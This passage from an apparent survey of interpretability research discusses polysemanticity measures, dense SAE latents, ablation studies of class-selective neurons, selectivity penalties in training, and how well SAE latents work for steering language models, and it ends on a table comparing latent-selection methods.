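Recognizing a shared concept requires describing it. Automatic methods for language models usually give each feature one description, which hides any further meanings. To avoid this, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each feature five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spread evenly over that range so that the strongest do not dominate. It turns each excerpt into a vector and sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each cluster and describes what they share.

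The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_5$ of the five descriptions:

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Despite its name, a low PRISM polysemanticity score indicates that a feature is polysemantic. An earlier automatic method had labeled one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic", but its PRISM descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. For another feature, the PRISM descriptions mentioned units of time for nearly every cluster, and a human annotator who saw the same excerpts wrote "time measurements" for those clusters.

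That annotator was one of the study's authors and rated only six features, so the high correlation with the score is weak evidence. Kopf and colleagues also tested the descriptions by generating texts to fit them and measuring how well the feature's activation separated these from ordinary texts. They measured separation by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85. With descriptions taken at random from other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, because picking the best of several guesses raises the score. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65 for the neuron's own descriptions and 0.52 for the random ones.

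The results for SAE latents were much worse. The best description averaged 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in Gemma 2. Part of this may be due to the measure, because latents are often at zero on both of the texts being compared, and ties earn no credit in the published formula. A latent that fired on half of the matching texts and on no others would score only 0.5. The low scores are not enough to conclude that the latents have no describable meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of latents need a separate check.

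Another weakness is that the method always divides the excerpts into five clusters, even when a feature has only one concept. A rare second meaning may also be lost inside a larger cluster. Describing each cluster separately can also make a shared-concept feature look mixed. For a feature like the Italy latent, one cluster might contain only ambulances and another only restaurants. The language model could describe both accurately without mentioning Italy, and the descriptions would then have low similarity. A simple remedy would be to give the model examples from all the clusters together, request one description, and test whether that description predicts activation as well as the five do.

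*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats scores judged by language models as proxies for monosemanticity. It also points out that inferring a reference list of a model's true concepts would require an SAE with about the right number of latents and with concepts that people could verify, and both conditions are hard to establish. Comparing a few specific explanations is more practical for an individual broad feature.

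### One word with several meanings

In text, the attribute that a feature's inputs share may be a word and not a meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), separates the two by comparing sentences in pairs. The two target words can be the same or different, and so can their meanings. "Bank" in two sentences about money has the same word and meaning. "Bank" for money and "bank" for a riverside share only the word, while two synonyms share only the meaning. For each kind of pair, the researchers measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the target words. They summarized the result as a ratio:

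$$R = \frac{\text{same word only} - \text{same meaning only}}{\text{both the same} - \text{both different}}$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. The study covered 407 ambiguous words and nine language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the ratio was positive in every model. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layers to 0.29 in the last, as expected if the model computes a word's meaning step by step.

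The effect remained in SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, where 18% to 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words responded about equally to two senses of the same word. The share was almost the same in an SAE with four times as many latents. But a latent can respond this way without detecting the word itself. For example, a latent that fires on all nouns, or near the start of a text, would respond equally to both senses of "bank".

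One latent in a GPT-2 SAE fired for 232 of the 407 ambiguous words tested, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell", at a similar strength for both senses. An automatic label called it a latent for "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which is clearly wrong, because the latent fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. That seems doubtful, since a latent that fires for so many words can't identify any of them. A latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs would also fire for many of the 407 words whatever it responded to. It may track a general property of the text unrelated to particular words.

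The study also estimates how shared words affect standard polysemanticity scores. These scores count a neuron as polysemantic when it fires on inputs with unrelated meanings, so a neuron that fires on both kinds of "bank" is counted as polysemantic. Among the neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. The estimate covers only flagged neurons and sentences chosen for their ambiguous words, and Ait Hou and Hwa warn against reading it as an overall error rate. The share would probably be much lower in ordinary text, because two sentences picked at random rarely contain the same ambiguous word.

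The effect on individual neurons was smaller. Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted an estimate of the inflation from the scores of neurons that respond reliably to particular words. The correction reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call it conservative because it covers only the 50 strongest such neurons for each word. Still, most flagged neurons remained flagged, so shared words explain some of the apparent polysemanticity, but far from all of it.

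Whether a latent for "bank" counts as monosemantic depends on the purpose. It responds to one coherent property, a word form, so it is a shared-concept feature in the same sense as the vision latent for the printed word "MILK". If it were labeled "finance", inputs about rivers would seem unrelated, but only because the label was wrong.

### Latents that fire very often

Some of the broadest features are dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a direct test of whether they are artefacts of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

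The new SAE had very few dense latents, whereas the SAE from the control had about as many as before. If the training method were responsible, the new SAE should have developed them again. Longer training did not reduce their number. The density therefore comes from something in the language model's activations. That something may not be a concept, because an SAE has to reconstruct any direction with a lot of variation, whether or not the direction is meaningful.

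Most of the latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which partly explains why they fired so often. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. If the quantity is seldom close to zero, one of the two will be active on almost every token.

Sun and colleagues sort dense latents into six types.

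| Type | What the latent follows or does |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is current in a particular text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of next token |
| Alphabet | Raises or lowers the probability of tokens with a given first letter |
| Meaningful-word | The part of speech of the token |
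| Principal component | The main directions of variation in the activations |

Position latents are the clearest shared-concept features in the table. Alphabet latents also have a simple description, but it concerns the model's output. One fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose probabilities it affected most began with R. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated it could easily conclude that it mixed several concepts.

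Context-binding latents fit neither category well. One pair of opposite latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues raised the activation of one latent in a pair and let the model continue the text. They then used a language model to classify which latent's examples the continuation resembled more. The result was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A list of such a latent's inputs across many texts would look like a mixture, although the latent may have had one meaning in each text. The researchers acknowledge that it might also have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

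There is therefore strong evidence that dense latents are not training artefacts, but the evidence that they are meaningful varies by type. Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents in this layer's SAE, and removing some of them changed how certain the model's predictions were, so they have a function. Classifying a latent as a principal component describes only its direction, and it may or may not represent a concept.

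### Splitting the features of a classifier

If a feature mixes several concepts, separating them should have some practical benefit. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests this with QPM, an image classifier in which each class has at most five features. A class's score is the sum of its features' activations. There are fewer features than classes, so most features have to serve several classes, and some serve classes with little in common.

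MonoQPM splits a trained network's features without changing the network. For each image that activates a feature, it records which ReLUs inside the network are on. Two images can produce the same activation through different paths in the network, and the ReLU patterns show the difference. The method reduces each pattern to a single number and clusters these numbers, using a statistical criterion to choose how many clusters there are. It treats each cluster as a separate concept and links each class to the concept it shows instead of to the whole feature.

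The researchers tested the method on CUBCars, which combines photographs of birds and cars. A bird and a car are very unlikely to share a real concept, so a feature that serves both is almost certainly mixed. MonoQPM separated the bird classes from the car classes in every such feature, with 100% accuracy. It was not given the dataset each image came from. However, one step in reducing the patterns to a single number uses linear discriminant analysis, which needs labeled groups. These were apparently the classes, so the separation was not entirely unsupervised.

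In practice, splitting mixed features makes the classifier's sets of possible answers smaller. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. In the original classifier, a car that activates a mixed feature also raises the scores of the birds linked to that feature, and some of these birds enter the set. Splitting the feature removes this interference. On ImageNet, MonoQPM achieved 88% coverage with sets 66% as large as the original classifier's.

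Both classifiers have the same coverage by design. Smaller sets mean that fewer wrong classes get high scores, which is useful but doesn't necessarily make the classifier's first choice more accurate.

It is also less certain that the ImageNet features were mixed. Dividing a coherent feature for dogs into breeds would reduce the number of wrong classes too. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that the separated concepts respond to image patches that are more alike than those the original features respond to, but almost any sensible division of a varied group would have this effect. The evidence from CUBCars is better, because the classifier did best with an average of two concepts per feature when the researchers varied that number with a simpler method. If finer divisions always helped, the classifier would have kept improving beyond two.

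### Classifying a broad feature

The head-and-throat latent for birds is a good test case because its description sounds plausible. Its top images share a white throat and black eyes, and Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret it as a visual attribute found across unrelated groups of birds.

The first step is to estimate how much of the breadth could be chance. With 30 images from each of 200 classes, a latent that fired at random on 2% of images would fire on three or more images in about four classes. The three firings each on the frigatebird and the boat-tailed grackle may therefore be chance, but the 18 on ringed kingfishers are far too many to be.

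The next step is to look for a narrower explanation of the remaining firings. Four of the top five classes are kingfishers, and they account for 44 of the 65 firings in the table. The latent could be a partial detector of kingfishers with a few false alarms.

The next step is to look for inputs that fit a description but do not activate the latent. Least terns and red-legged kittiwakes have white throats and dark eyes, but neither is among the latent's top classes, so those two traits are not enough to activate it. The kingfisher explanation is also incomplete. CUB-200 includes a fifth kingfisher, the pied kingfisher, which is not among the top classes either, so the latent fires on at most about 10% of its images. Pelagic cormorants fit neither description because they are dark all over, but they account for only four firings.

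The last step is to choose new inputs for which the explanations make different predictions. Covering the head and throat in pictures of ringed kingfishers should stop a head-pattern latent from firing, but a latent for kingfishers in general might still fire on the body. Editing the same head pattern onto other birds should activate only the head-pattern latent. If the latent still fired on cormorants with their heads covered, it would have an unrelated trigger and would therefore be mixed. CUB-200 also has labels for the visible attributes in each picture, so an easier first test would be to compare how often the latent fires on kingfishers without a visible white throat and on other birds with one.

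Until someone runs these tests, "partial detector of some kingfishers" describes the latent's known firings better than "white throat and black eyes". The latent could still be detecting a more specific head pattern that these kingfishers share with a few other birds.

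## Whether class-selective features matter to a model's predictions

A feature can detect a class almost perfectly and still have no effect on the model's predictions, since later layers may not use it or may get the same information from other features. Researchers measure a feature's effect by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero and seeing how the model's output changes. Early ablation experiments on class selectivity were done on neurons, and their results seemed to conflict.

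### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's class selectivity predicts how much removing it harms the network. They used three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they counted each feature map, the output of one filter at every position in the image, as one unit. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured the change in the network's loss on test images, and compared it with the unit's selectivity index, which is 1 for a unit active on only one class.

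On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In a layer-by-layer calculation, nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information gave similar results.

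Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network. The correlation doesn't show that they do, because a unit whose removal does little damage may simply be unnecessary. They also noted that they had tested only class selectivity, so the results may not apply to units that respond to a colour or a texture.

### Damage that the average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms.

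A loss in one class barely changes overall accuracy. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so the 23-point loss on youth hostels lowers the average by 0.06 points. Even if removing a unit took a class from perfect accuracy to zero, the average would fall by only 0.27 points. Averaging dilutes the loss much less on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, yet Morcos and colleagues found their clearest negative correlation there. Dilution therefore explains part of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

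For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. This figure needs a baseline, because the worst-hit of several hundred classes will lose accuracy by chance alone. Suppose removing a unit changed 2% of a classifier's answers at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. On ImageNet, with 50 test images for each of 1,000 classes, the worst-hit class would usually have about four fewer correct answers, a drop of 8 points, even though the unit had nothing to do with that class.

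Zhou and colleagues ran a good control for this, in which they removed a random direction instead of a unit. They did this by rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating them back. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did. The affected classes also made sense. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs.

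It is less clear that selectivity predicts this damage. Zhou and colleagues considered selectivity a good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) replied that the rank correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any class was only about 0.22 in magnitude. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

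In a second analysis, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would harm most, using the unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of the units in networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Selectivity is evidently much better for predicting which class a unit's removal will harm most than for predicting how much it will harm that class.

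The bed unit detects a concept shared across classes, not a single class. Beds appear in several kinds of room, and removing the unit hurt several classes. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well each unit matched a human-labeled concept, and this match predicted the worst class drop less well than class selectivity did. They took this to mean that concept units spread their contribution over more classes.

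When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation or dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), individual units became less important to individual classes. The convolutional networks in the earlier study used batch normalisation, while the basic AlexNet did not, so the two groups' networks may also have differed in how much they relied on individual units.

### Removing many units

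Removing units one at a time can miss those that share a function. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the first five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Because they chose units by their effect on accuracy, the experiment shows that much of a class's accuracy can depend on a few units, but not that those units are selective.

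Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons in order of selectivity instead. They recorded whether each neuron was on or off, which we can call *T*, and compared its distribution on each class *y* with its distribution on all inputs. The neuron's selectivity is the largest of these differences:

$$\max_y D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T \mid y)\,\Vert\,P(T)\big)$$

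Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one of them scores 2.30 nats, and one that is on for five scores 0.69. Mutual information would instead give the second neuron the higher score.

Amjad and colleagues used small, fully connected networks and averaged their results over 35 to 50 training runs. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random, in line with the earlier finding. When they ranked neurons within each layer instead, the result reversed for networks with ReLUs, and removing neurons with high mutual information or high selectivity generally did the most damage.

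This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, but selectivity and importance are negatively correlated across all four neurons. First-layer neurons tend to be unselective, and they tend to be important because every later layer depends on their output.

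The paradox doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, since Morcos and colleagues also looked within layers and found no positive relationship. Batch normalisation may again be part of the reason, because Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. They also found an exception in a ReLU network trained on pictures of clothing, where removing the *least* selective neurons from the second layer did more damage than removing random ones. Selectivity is therefore a weak guide to importance within a layer, and only in some networks.

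Their experiments also show that removing neurons one at a time can badly mislead researchers about which neurons matter. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. Almost any one of them would have looked unimportant if they had removed it alone.

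### Training a network to be less selective

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that ablation cannot tell us whether a network needs selective units. An important property can look useless when a unit is removed, because another unit may carry the same information. A property can also look more important than it is, because the later layers learned their weights with the unit in place. Damage from removing the unit shows that this network relies on it, but a network trained without such a unit might have done equally well.

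They therefore changed the training itself, by adding selectivity to the loss that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network assigns to class *c*. The second term contains $\mu_{SI}$, the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify inputs. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

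Without the extra term, a ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) reached 51.57% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and its mean selectivity was 0.35. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity about 20-fold, almost to zero, and accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

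The average unit in these networks had only a modest class preference to begin with. A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its favourite class as to the average of the others, and at 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6. So the experiment mostly shows that networks can do without modest class preferences. It provides less evidence about the few highly selective units, and none about selectivity for concepts other than classes.

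The penalty might also move class-selective information from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity. On average, these were less selective under stronger penalties, so the information had not merely moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, they stayed about as selective as before. Because SAE latents read combinations of neurons, this exception means an SAE might find class-selective latents even in a layer whose neurons are unselective.

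Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% with α at 5. That low figure is not very surprising, because a gain in selectivity could offset a large increase in classification loss. Raising mean selectivity from 0.35 to 1 would lower the total loss by 3.25, while a network that guessed evenly among 200 classes would have a classification loss of 5.3. The results for weak rewards are better evidence that extra selectivity is harmful. With α at 0.1, the same rise in selectivity would lower the total loss by only 0.065, yet rewarded networks were already less accurate than penalised ones.

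These findings are consistent with the ablation results for individual classes. One network can depend on its waterfall unit to recognise waterfalls, while another, trained with a penalty on selectivity, recognises them from many less selective units. A selective feature can therefore matter to its class without much affecting average accuracy, and a network can learn the task without many selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by the same two authors, warns that pictures of what activates a neuron encourage people to assume the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, an assumption that has to be tested separately.

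### Selectivity early in training

Networks learn many class-selective units, which is odd if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity in a 50-layer network over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell back over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

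The researchers then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers, with α at −20. The network ended up clearly less accurate than normal if they applied the penalty from the start of training, but its accuracy was almost unaffected if they waited one to five epochs. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons help the network begin to learn, and that those found in the early and middle layers after training are largely left over from that early period.

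They also suggest a mechanism. In the first few epochs, the early and late layers represented images much more similarly than they did later in training, as we would expect if the network was still nearly linear. Class-selective neurons in early layers could then have offered a crude shortcut to the answer.

Another possible explanation is that a penalty 20 times as strong as the one that improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet disturbs a newly initialised network whatever it penalises. With α at −1, applying the penalty from the start of training made little difference. Strongly rewarding selectivity instead of penalising it during the first four epochs also harmed training. A control with an equally strong penalty on a property unrelated to classes would help to separate the two explanations.

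The importance of class selectivity depends on the layer and the stage of training. When neurons were ablated at different epochs, removing the most selective ones from the early and middle layers generally did more damage early in training than later, but removing random neurons did even more damage at every epoch. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

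### Switching off SAE latents

A similar experiment can be done with an SAE's latents. Lim and colleagues used their patch-based SAE, PatchSAE, to study how CLIP classifies ImageNet pictures. Each class name is put into a short text, and CLIP chooses the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. The researchers replaced the activations in a late layer of the image network with the SAE's reconstruction, then left chosen latents out of the reconstruction.

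| Activations used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP's own | 68.25% |
| SAE reconstruction with all latents | 64.82% |
| SAE reconstruction with no latents | 0.1% |

The reconstruction alone lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, so the fair baseline for removing latents is 64.82%. With every latent off, the reconstruction is the same for every image, and accuracy is 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

The researchers counted how often each latent was active in a class's training images, then removed the latents that were active most often for that class. This lowered accuracy sharply. Removing the same number of random latents, or of the latents most active across the whole dataset, had little effect until the number removed was large.

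Removing 100 random latents is a weak control. Only about 149 of the 49,152 latents are active on an average patch, so this would switch off only 0.3 active latents per patch on average. The latents most active for a class fire far more often in its pictures, and removing them changes the reconstruction much more. The latents that are common across the dataset make a better control because they also fire often. Removing them has little effect, which shows that frequent firing alone does not make a latent important for this task.

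Lim and colleagues also tried keeping only a class's most frequent latents, and accuracy rose as they kept more. This result is harder to interpret because the choice of latents seems to depend on the image's correct class. If so, part of the accuracy could come from the choice itself.

### What the masking test says about reused latents

The researchers chose latents by how often they fire within a class, not by label entropy. A latent for yellow could be among the most frequent for both school buses and lemons. The latents whose removal hurt predictions may therefore include shared-concept features as well as class detectors, so the result doesn't show that class detectors matter more than reused features.

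Classification accuracy also measures only whether a latent helps to separate the listed classes, so some reused latents can have little effect on it. A latent that is equally active on every image shifts all the images' vectors in the same way, so it cannot help to tell a hen from a school bus. A latent for black-and-white photographs may vary widely between images without indicating which object they show. CLIP could use both latents for other purposes, such as matching a picture to a caption that mentions its style.

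A different list of classes could change the result, just as it can change label entropy. The classes in the DTD dataset, which Lim and colleagues also tested, are textures, so a latent for stripes would be more directly useful there than on ImageNet.

A latent's importance to the model's predictions can change even when the latents and classes are held fixed. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, which adds a few trainable vectors to the inputs and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. On half of the classes in a collection of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 56% to 88%, yet the most active latents for each class hardly changed. On average, about 10.8 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and almost none moved between high and low activity. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly gave the model new ways to connect existing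 concepts to classes. If so, no statistic of a latent's activations, including its entropy and activation rate, can fully determine its effect on predictions.

### Later tests on selective features

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found class-specific damage in other kinds of model. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 neurons that its method had linked to both classical music and jazz. This affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons did, and accuracy on country and pop improved. The study calls these neurons class-specific, but they were linked to two genres, so the result is also evidence that a feature shared by a few classes can matter.

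*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applied SAEs to a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. Removing latents tuned to one orientation of a striped pattern made that orientation harder to decode but had little effect on the others. Removing latents linked to SST cells, a type of nerve cell, reduced accuracy in identifying those cells from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not change accuracy for another type, VIP cells. These class-specific effects are good evidence that selective latents can carry information about their own class that the model does not fully duplicate elsewhere.

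*SALVE* (2025) found that some classes depend much more than others on the latent most strongly associated with them. It gradually suppressed that latent and recorded accuracy on each class. The differences persisted across SAEs trained from different initial weights, even though each SAE learned different latents. *SALVE* attributes the differences mainly to the underlying model. Two latents with the same label entropy could therefore have very different effects, because the model has more backup features for one class than for the other.

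These experiments show the effect of removing selective features, but a direct comparison with shared features needs a stricter design. The two groups should have similar activation rates and contribute about equally to the reconstruction, so that removing either changes the model's activations by a similar amount. The test should also include questions that depend on the shared concept. For a CLIP latent for yellow, it should check whether removing the latent makes the model confuse a yellow bus with a red one, as well as whether the model still recognises a bus.

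## Why a monosemantic feature may be no use for editing

Ablation can show that a model uses a feature, but a feature that is useful for editing must also change the output in the intended way and leave other outputs alone. Two common kinds of edit are steering and erasure. Steering raises or lowers a latent's activation to change what the model produces, for example to make a language model write about hair. Erasure removes latents so that the model can no longer recognise or produce something, such as one class of images.

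A latent's label entropy is a poor guide to what steering with the latent will do, because entropy depends on which inputs the encoder makes the latent fire on, while steering uses the decoder direction. If we replaced every decoder direction with a random one, each latent would still fire on the same inputs and have the same entropy, but steering with it would have a different effect.

### Input scores and output scores

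Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They start with the logit lens, which estimates which words a latent promotes. A language model's final matrix turns its last activation vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. The logit lens applies this matrix directly to a latent's decoder direction, as if there were no layers in between. Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens with the highest logits for each latent.

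The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. To find these tokens, the researchers take up to 100 texts in which the latent fires strongly and pick the token with the highest activation in each.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent on the prompt. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, they calculate

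$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is the value of *P* with the intervention minus its value without it. The rank makes almost no difference to the score, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a token with a probability of 0.1 cannot rank below tenth, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9999. In practice, a high output score means that amplifying the latent makes one of its listed tokens much more probable.

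One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers steered with it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had forms of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A search for latents that fire on the word "hair" would have missed this one. Judged by what it fires on, the "primary" latent would have seemed an excellent choice for steering.

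Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted words that *follow* the word they detect. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

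### How much selection improves steering

To test the output score, the researchers steered with each latent on 50 prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping the same number of latents at random made no difference. Selection also helped within late layers, where the average started at about 0.8, so choosing late layers does not fully explain the improvement.

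This test is partly circular, since the same list of 20 tokens defines both the output score and the measure of success. A latent whose list did not match its label would still score well. AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is more independent. A language model gives each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so a text that just repeats "hair" scores badly. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

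| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

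Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the scores AxBench reported. Relative to their own rerun, selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The comparison with the rerun is fairer, because the rerun used different instructions for the model to follow and the judge's ratings may also vary.

The comparison with other methods is less certain because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so discarding a latent also discards its concept. The selected SAE scores cover only the concepts that were kept, while the other methods' scores cover all of them. Some concepts may be easier to steer with any method, so scoring ReFT-r1 and LoRA on only the kept concepts would show how much selection closes the remaining gap.

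Still, these results make it hard to argue that SAEs are inherently bad at steering. In May 2026, SAEs also came close to a fine-tuned reference on AxBench after researchers used supervision to choose and label the latents. Poorly chosen and poorly labeled latents evidently explain much of the original result. But supervision requires labeled examples of the concept, and not needing them is one of the attractions of SAE steering.

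### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged interpretability scores and AxBench steering scores separately over 100 latents.

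The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a description of a latent to predict which of 14 held-out excerpts activate it. Ten of the excerpts are random. A model that always predicted no activation would score 0.71 if none of those ten activated the latent, which leaves a fairly narrow range for differences between SAEs.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is the fraction of pairs of SAEs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the fraction that are in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a randomly chosen pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one therefore has about a 65% chance of being better at steering, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated.

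Some of this relationship may come from sparsity, which can affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative for those with more than 500. All these figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so we can't infer from them whether the latents that are easiest to explain within one SAE are also the best for steering.

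### Selecting latents by their effect on confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to choose latents, called Δ Token Confidence. In their experiments, it compares the probability $p_{\max}$ of the model's most likely next token before and after amplifying the latent:

$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\max}^{\text{after}} + \ln p_{\max}^{\text{before}}$$

For example, if amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is −1.39. A positive value means the model has become less certain. Wang and colleagues look for large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, ΔC does not depend on *which* token becomes more likely, so it measures the size of a latent's effect but not whether that effect fits the latent's label.

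| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

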